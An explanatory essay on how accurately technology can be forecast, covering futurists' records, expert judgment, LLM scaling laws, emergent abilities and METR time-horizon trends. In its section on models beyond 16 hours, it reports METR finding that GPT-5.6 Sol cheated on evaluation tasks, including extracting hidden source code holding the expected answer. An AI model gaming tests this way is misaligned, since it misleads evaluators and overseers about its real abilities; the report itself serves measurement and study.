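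### Futurists and science fiction writers

Scores vary even more when forecasters mark their own work. Hinesight, the blog of futurist Andy Hines, gives a success rate of about 67% for him and his colleagues. Inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% of his predictions were exactly right and only 3% were wrong. When programmer Dan Luu scored well-known futurists in 2022, he gave Kurzweil about 7%, and most of the others did little better. Luu and Kurzweil may not have scored the same predictions, but a gap this large must also reflect how generously each read vague statements.

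Luu thought that futurists with poor records tended to apply one big idea to every subject, such as that all technology improves exponentially. He thought people with good records usually knew the field in detail. This is plausible, but he chose the forecasters and judged the results himself.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reached a milder conclusion that year in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*. He had commissioned the research group Arb to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did best, Heinlein did badly and Clarke was in between. Karnofsky argued that this record did not justify dismissing long-range forecasting as hopeless, as people often do. His conclusion is compatible with Luu's results, because a few futurists might forecast reasonably well even if most do not, but knowing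 that good forecasters exist is not enough to identify them in advance.

### Information technology was easier to predict

Researchers who disagree about overall accuracy have found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than those about other fields. In Albright's study, about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found better results for computers and robotics, although they could not explain why from their data.

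In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti examined a set of forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Experts judged the forecasts quite accurate overall, but much more accurate about gathering and processing information than about physical effects, such as those of weapons.

A likely reason is that the cost of computing fell steadily for decades. A forecaster in 1967 only needed to know that computers would be cheap enough for most businesses by 2000, not how anyone would build them. Human hibernation had no similar trend, and researchers could not even list the steps needed to achieve it. This contrast supports the idea that a technology is easier to forecast when there is a measure of its progress, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Computing also received enormous investment, and many of its uses needed little beyond better versions of machines that already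 worked.

### What happens to expertise over longer periods

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasts, collecting 27,450 predictions, mostly about politics and economics, from 284 experts. Their accuracy fell towards chance as the forecast horizon lengthened, but remained significantly above it. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, summarises the result as no better than random guessing, which Tarsney points out is too pessimistic.

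The decline in accuracy was also modest, according to figures from Tetlock's 2005 book that Muehlhauser reproduces. For forecasts of one or two years, the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average. For longer forecasts, usually of three to five years, the gap was about 16 points. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to 13%.

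Educated people from outside the field predicted about 14% of the variation at short range and 13% at longer range, so the experts' small advantage had disappeared within five years. Hardly any of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published these results, so the results cannot show how accurate forecasts are at that range.

In a 2023 paper on "slow-motion variables", political conditions that rarely change, Tetlock and three colleagues returned to the longer forecasts. These were made in 1988 and 1997 and covered the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy also fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage in short-range forecasts.

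This last result suggests that researchers can learn something about long-range expertise without waiting 25 years. If specialists can't beat generalists over five years, there is little reason to expect them to do so over 25. However, the researchers deliberately chose subjects that gave forecasters a good chance. When borders rarely change, a forecaster can be right most of the time by predicting no change, whereas someone who forecasts a new technology is usually predicting change.

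*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed 743 predictions that Open Philanthropy staff had made about grants and later scored. The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than always answering 50%. Somewhat unexpectedly, scores showed no clear relation to the length of the forecast. Prieto suggested that staff may avoid long-range questions that look especially hard, so their long-range predictions could be easier in other ways.

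Only 13% of Open Philanthropy's predictions covered four years or more, and staff usually scored their own. The predictions were mostly well calibrated, but events that staff considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time. Only eight predictions were in that range, so this is weak evidence of overconfidence.

### When to trust expert judgment

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau tried to explain why studies of experts had produced such different results. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters performed well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers performed poorly. He argued that the difference lay mainly in their tasks. Experts tend to do well when what they judge is stable and fairly predictable, the task repeats, and they get feedback. It also helps if they can break the problem into parts and analyse it objectively.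 They do worse with unique problems and when predicting human behaviour.

Several of these features resemble the properties of an articulated framework, especially the breakdown into parts and the data from earlier cases. Shanteau's explanation therefore suggests that a framework could improve judgmental forecasts as well as plans, though he did not test technology forecasts.

Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors in judgment, and Gary Klein for studying experts, such as firefighters, who make good decisions under pressure. In a 2009 paper, they agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had a chance to learn those cues through practice and prompt feedback. The environment can still involve uncertainty. Poker players cannot see their opponents' cards, for example, but they play enough hands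 to learn the odds. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

Long-range technology forecasters rarely get prompt feedback. Someone who makes their first 20-year forecast at 30 will learn the result at 50, which leaves little time to practise with more forecasts of that length.

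## What can scaling laws predict about an AI model before it is trained?

AI developers can predict how well a large model will do by training a series of much smaller, cheaper models and fitting a scaling law to the results. Of the forecasting methods in AI, this is the closest to the formula engineers use to calculate how far a bridge will sag. Developers can test these forecasts within months instead of decades.

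### A formula for the loss

Developers first train a language model to predict text. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

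Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The largest had about 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They fitted this formula to the losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. The first term, *E*, is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. Both the second and third terms are power laws, like Wright's law for costs, so doubling the parameters always reduces the second by 21%, and doubling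 the data always reduces the third by 18%.

The researchers then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model the formula gives:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

An earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but only 300 billion training tokens. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, is roughly 6*ND*, so the two models took about the same compute to train. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, which implies that Chinchilla should be better. Chinchilla did score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. The comparison tested whether the formula extrapolates, because Chinchilla was more than four times as large as any model in the fit, but Hoffmann and colleagues noted that they had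 only these two runs at that scale.

An earlier scaling law, published in 2020, implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. They attributed part of the difference to a training setting that the earlier team had kept the same for every run, which made models trained on less data perform worse than they could have. Several companies had meanwhile trained very large models on only about 300 billion tokens. A scaling law that fits its data well can still be misleading if researchers don't set up the small runs as they would set up a large one.

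### How certain are the constants?

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. They fitted the same formula and got different constants:

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

The difference arose partly because the original team's fitting program stopped too early, as the team later confirmed. The published paper also rounded *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the third term about 13% too large for a typical dataset.

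For Chinchilla, the new constants give a loss of 1.97 instead of 1.94, a small change. The choice of constants matters more when extrapolating to larger models trained on more data. Suppose a developer wants a loss of 1.80 and increases Chinchilla's size and data by equal factors. With the original constants, both must grow about 15-fold, which takes about 225 times as much compute. With the new constants, no amount of compute is enough, because the loss can't fall below 1.82. But the estimate of that floor has a standard error of 0.03, so a loss of 1.80 may still be possible.

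The constants also depend on the training text and on which models researchers include. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports two fits to models trained on Wikipedia, using runs that covered different combinations of model size and data. The value of *A* was about 4.3 million in one fit and 239 in the other. A better formula can help when the runs cover a narrow range of these combinations. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula and compares it with the Chinchilla formula. Its errors on the most distant test models were 84% smaller for one limited set of runs, but only about 6% smaller for a fuller set.

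### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt to predict a large model's performance in advance. OpenAI fitted a simpler law, *L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *C* is training compute, to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the law to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, without using any partial results, and the prediction was very accurate.

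OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's ability to write short Python functions that work, as measured by the HumanEval set of programming problems. It based the prediction on models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The law predicts the average logarithm of the pass rate, not the percentage of problems solved. Small models solve the hardest problems too rarely for their pass rates to be measured, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that the predictions for most of the other groups were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

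In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, so anyone extending the trend would have forecast that GPT-4 would do worse still. Instead, accuracy rose sharply with GPT-4.

OpenAI registered the coding predictions before training finished, which makes them much better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But the company chose which predictions to publish, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because it kept GPT-4's size and compute secret. The report also contains no advance prediction for the simulated bar exam, where GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor in about the bottom 10%.

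### Sudden abilities

A lower loss means a model predicts text better, but most people want to know what the model will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. The paper called these abilities emergent and argued that extrapolating from small models could not have predicted them. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, after which scores rose sharply. LaMDA, another family of models, needed about 10²³ operations.

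Some failures persisted as models grew, which misled researchers about the cause. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training method might be responsible. PaLM, a later model of broadly similar design trained with about eight times as much compute, did better than guessing.

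*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* will complete the task with probability *p*²⁰, assuming mistakes are independent. The table shows what happens if each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per step.

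| Relative compute | Errors per step | 20-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 60% |

Someone who gave the first two models a test of 100 such tasks would probably see scores of 0 and 1 and conclude that the extra compute had not helped. If they had counted individual mistakes instead, they would have seen the error rate halve. They could then have predicted the fourth model's score of 36% by assuming that the error rate would keep halving. Real models behave somewhat like this on addition. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models got more and more of the digits right, with no sudden jump, according to Quanta Magazine.

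Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved steadily while the scores stayed flat. But they couldn't predict from this when the scores would start to rise. They also saw jumps on classification tasks such as Word in Context, where the model gives one short answer and partial credit makes no sense.

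Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, objected that a smooth measure can show progress where there is none. For example, suppose two models ignore the question, and one always puts 100% on the first of four options while the other puts 25% on each. If the answers are evenly spread, both will be right a quarter of the time. Yet the second model's Brier score, summed over the four options, is 0.75, which is better than the first model's 1.5. Du and colleagues found that, even with continuous measures, some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold.

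Chance can also affect a model's capabilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks, such as adding longer numbers than those in training, the models tended to either succeed or fail, with few in between. This split remained when performance was measured on a continuous scale. For tasks like these, a forecaster might at best predict the probability that a training run will succeed.

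A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some, but not all, reported jumps. For forecasting, whether a jump is real matters less than whether measurements of small models can show that it is coming. In the 20-step example, researchers can clearly see the jump coming if they count the steps, but they need to know beforehand what to count.

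### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also difficult to forecast, even though these tests have no long chain of steps. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) investigated this with five model families and twelve tests. For each question, it examined how closely a model's result followed its training compute, using a series of measures from the log probability of the correct answer to whether the model chose it.

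On a test of school science questions, the log probability that models assigned to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Only 40% had a correlation that high when the score compared the correct answer with the wrong options, and the share fell further when the score counted only whether the model's answer was right.

The wrong options are much of the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and each of three wrong answers 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. It picks the correct answer. A larger model gives the correct answer 4% but one of the wrong answers 5%, so it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to predict the probabilities of specific wrong answers as well as the correct one.

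Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which is continuous, did not make performance predictable. A smooth measure can therefore be as hard to predict as one with jumps.

### How often do predictions of task scores work?

Researchers usually predict a test score in two stages, from compute to loss and then from loss to score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked the second stage on 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relation for 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were noisy or showed no trend.

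The same task could also give different results in different experiments. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used different model designs and numbers of answer choices. In a second case, a trend was invisible in one study only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% figure is not a general success rate for such predictions, because Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects and suggested that better methods might overcome these problems.

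Forecast errors can be small even when the curve is irregular. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that ordinary S-shaped laws had an average error of 3.56 percentage points across 66 tasks. A neural network that learned from earlier training runs reduced this to 1.99 points. These averages may overstate how well both methods forecast, since a score that hardly changes is easy to predict.

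Predictions are worst when the small models score near zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving models hints that make each problem easier, so that even weak models get some right. Fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the method predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ on school mathematics problems to within 3 percentage points. The model scored 25.9%, whereas a standard law fitted to the same small models predicted about 13%. The standard law's forecast barely improved when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² operations. Across three tests, including very difficult ones, hints reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

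This is a substantial improvement on the kind of task that looked unpredictable in 2022. But the model trained with 10²³ operations used about a third of the compute of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A successful forecast at that scale is weaker evidence about the largest models of 2026, which outsiders usually cannot compare with smaller versions built in the same way.

The link between loss and ability also depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their losses match, even if their designs differ. When the data differ, comparing losses can be misleading. Lourie and colleagues found that measuring loss on a different sample of text could reverse which of two training datasets looked better for a task. A developer who changes the data between the small runs and the large one therefore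 loses much of the basis for the forecast.

### Training and computing beyond the first stage

The laws discussed so far describe pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Developers then adjust the model in further stages known as post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can change scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. It therefore estimates the highest scores that models with a given amount of compute are likely to reach, instead of a single expected score.

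Reinforcement learning has become an important part of post-training. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the compute for this stage, *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* controls how steep the curve is. This *A* and *B* are unrelated to those in the formula for loss. The researchers found that a curve fitted to the early part of a run closely matched the final result.

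Early scores alone can be misleading. Suppose two methods start from zero with *B* = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half of it after 1 unit of compute, while the second has a ceiling of 70% and needs 4 units to get halfway. After 1 unit, the first method leads by 25% to 14%. After 16 units, the second leads by 56% to 47%. The researchers observed such reversals in practice, so they recommend comparing methods by their fitted curves.

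Scaling laws for reinforcement learning are less mature than those for pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the field still lacks a guiding principle for predictable scaling. Its laws worked in two video game environments for runs with up to 100 times as much compute as those used to fit them. The choice of measure also mattered, since Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against one another, were much more predictable than average game scores.

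Developers can also spend more computing power when a model answers. The simplest way is to let it try a question *k* times. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) studies the resulting success rate, which counts a question as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of solving the question is:

Chance of success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A test with one question at *p* = 50% and another at 0.1% has an average success rate of 25% with one attempt, 55% with 100 and 82% with 1,000. Two tests with the same average on the first attempt can therefore improve at very different rates, depending on how many of their questions are nearly impossible. The calculation also assumes that someone can recognise the correct attempt. That is often easy for code, which people can run, but much harder for medical or legal advice.

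### A result for a budget

The six properties of an articulated framework apply much better to a model's loss than to what the model can do. These ratings are rough judgments, like those for the four historical plans.

| Property | Pretraining loss | Ability at a particular task |
|---|---|---|
| Test of success | Yes | Yes, if a good test exists |
| Breakdown into parts | Partly | Rarely |
| Known relation from inputs to results | Yes | For some tasks |
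| Measure of distance remaining | Partly | For some tasks |
| List of unknowns, with experiments | Yes | Partly |
| Data from earlier cases | Yes | Yes, if small models score above zero |

Developers can get more data for a scaling law by training more small models, whereas a firm planning a nuclear plant can't build 400 small ones first to improve its forecast. But even an exact prediction of a model's loss doesn't show how far the model is from doing a scientist's job, because nobody knows what loss that would require, or whether a low loss would be enough.

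A scaling law also predicts loss for a given compute budget, not for a given date. With the original Chinchilla constants, a loss of 1.80 takes about 225 times Chinchilla's compute. If the compute in the largest training runs grew fourfold every year, developers would reach that amount in about four years. If it only doubled every year, they would need almost eight. The growth rate depends on chip prices, electricity and how much investors are willing to spend, none of which appear in the formula. Better data or training methods could also reduce the compute required, so forecasters would have to predict those improvements as well as future budgets.

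## Can trends in measured AI ability be extended to a date?

Forecasters can avoid predicting compute budgets by measuring each new model's ability and extending the trend over time, as Farmer and Lafond did with costs. This requires a measure that stays meaningful for years, and most AI tests don't.

In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released Tier 4 of its FrontierMath test, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. About 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the technology site QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between strong models. Epoch had by then replaced the original problems with a corrected set of 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

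Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a specialised harness and 62.7% with the standard one on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments.

Researchers keep writing harder tests. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced one called GDPx in November, and the best model scored 12%. But new tests have no past scores from which to project a trend, and scores on old tests can't rise any further. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the test scores of models in 2035, because tests hard enough for those models don't exist yet. Forecasters therefore need a single scale that covers both the easy tests of the past and harder ones.

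### Measuring tasks in human time

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring AI ability by how long tasks take a skilled person. Most of them worked at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, took people a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program for testing financial trades, took about eight hours.

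Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers averaged the times of those who succeeded. They then had each model try each task about eight times and fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% to 0% as tasks get longer:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and *β* controls how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.6 would have a 77% chance of success on a 30-minute task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon would be about 24 minutes.

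A time horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long a model can work. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of regularly updated results, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

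Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. On average, it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers trusted this rate more than any single model's horizon. If their tasks happened to be easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the slope of the line would hardly change.

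### From 12 hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to tasks of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. They chose this length partly because many new employees start to be useful after about a month. Their central estimate for the first model able to do tasks this long was mid-2029.

A forecaster can now start from a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours from there takes log₂(167/12), or about 3.8 doublings. The doubling times in the table come from Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks and results published in January (METR, 2026).

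| Models used to estimate the trend | Doubling time | Wait from February 2026 | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 745 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 498 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 338 days | January 2027 |

The choice of starting year alone moves the date by 13 months, and the published error range doesn't cover that difference. For the trend since 2023, METR's 95% confidence interval is 107 to 161 days, which gives dates from March to October 2027 and excludes both other dates in the table.

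The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though they grew at about the same rate. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings, which delays the date by 7, 10 or 15 months, depending on the doubling time.

The date also depends on whose completion times are used to measure task length. When METR used real fixes to its own software as tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will match an experienced employee would have to shorten the horizon by a similar factor, which delays the forecast date by 10 to 18 months at the middle doubling time. So the date can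 be unreliable even when the forecaster is confident about the slope.

### Why did the trend speed up?

Using only the most recent data makes sense if whatever sped up progress in 2024 will continue. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of developers' compute and can no longer be expanded as quickly. The recent record is also short, which makes the estimated growth rate less reliable, and Farmer and Lafond's formula shows that the effect of errors in an estimated rate grows with the length of the forecast.

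Progress could also speed up if AI models help build their successors. METR studied this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

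Outsiders can't check this conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration. He argues that much of it came from catching up with competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

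Public data can't be used to determine how much compute contributed to the trend across the industry. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined records for 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Developers of closed models usually keep their compute secret, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR horizon. A line fitted to those seven points can't separate the effect of compute from that of better data or training methods.

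Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and he chose the systems instead of listing every release, so the proportions describe only his sample. Even so, the gap he found affects forecasts because, without enough models that have both measurements, forecasters have to extrapolate horizons by date and can't tell whether a cut in spending would slow the trend.

### How new tasks changed the rate

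When METR revised its tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73, removed 15 and changed 53 others. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

The revision made recent progress look faster.

| Models used to estimate the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
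| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considered the revised set better overall, but acknowledged that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

Costa measured the change by comparing the old and new horizons of seven models that METR had tested on both sets of tasks. On logarithmic scales, the slope of the new horizons against the old was 1.206, so two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 2 on the old tasks would differ by a factor of about 2.3 on the new ones. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left the doubling time unchanged.

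This stretching is enough to account for the faster trend. Dividing the old doubling times of 165 and 109 days by 1.206 gives 137 and 90 days, close to METR's new figures of 131 and 89. The agreement suggests that most of the apparent speed-up between the two versions came from the change in tasks. It isn't independent confirmation, because both calculations use METR's results for many of the same models.

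The slope is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Costa calculated that with seven models he could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 models. He also treated the old horizons as error-free, which tends to make the estimated slope too shallow.

Joining results from two different tests into one trend is harder still. Costa compared six models on the MMLU exam and its more difficult successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 1.31 when he used percentages and 0.98 when he converted them to log odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The choice of scale therefore determines whether the new test appears to widen the differences between models or leave them nearly unchanged.

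In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut delays the 167-hour date by one to two months, a much smaller effect than that of the choice of starting year.

### Models beyond 16 hours

In May 2026, METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly all of the tasks, the estimated task length at which its success rate falls to 50% depends on a few long tasks or exceeds the length of every task.

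Starting from 12 hours in February, all three trends would have passed this 16-hour limit by the end of April. By late November 2026, they imply horizons of about 33, 55 and 113 hours. Those values are far enough apart for a measurement to show which trend was closest, but METR cannot reliably measure horizons that long with these tasks.

Cheating caused a further problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

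METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11, 71 or 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating. At 11 hours, the model is slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6, but at 270 hours it is past the working month that the extrapolations place between 2027 and 2028. The estimates span 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the middle rate.

METR has also used other kinds of evidence. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September on five tasks, including competing to train a small language model quickly and rating a set of arguments. Five tasks can show whether a model has a particular ability, but a point on a trend line based on so few tasks would be very uncertain.

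### Joining many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids human times and takes its scale from the test scores themselves. Anson Ho and colleagues described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They give every model a capability *C* and every test a difficulty *D*, and assume that they are related by:

Score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *α* measures how sharply the test separates models. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores together. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models connect those tests.

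For example, suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 120, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and *α* is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 135 scores 82% on the easy test and 18% on the hard one. A model at 150 scores 95% and 50%. The easy test is nearly saturated, but scores from models that took both tests show how much harder the hard one is, so the scale can continue upwards.

GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch's scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. Epoch has estimated the rate of increase since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

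An overall index can hide differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. At 14 points a year, the six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress. A forecaster who uses the software engineering score could therefore get a different date from one who uses the overall index.

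The index also has no natural target, since no score means that a model can do a particular job. Forecasters can instead convert points into time horizons. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, this gives 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's rate since 2023.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had tested. METR's measurements become unreliable beyond 16 hours, so nobody can check whether five points still correspond to a doubling there. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, converted scores on Anthropic's similar index and estimated that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the old relation continues beyond 16 hours.

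### Do independent measures agree?

Defenders of these extrapolations argue that several measures have risen together, so a flaw in any one of them can't explain the trend. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* quotes a critic who makes this case using METR's time horizons, Epoch's index and RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the forecasting group AI Futures Project called METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

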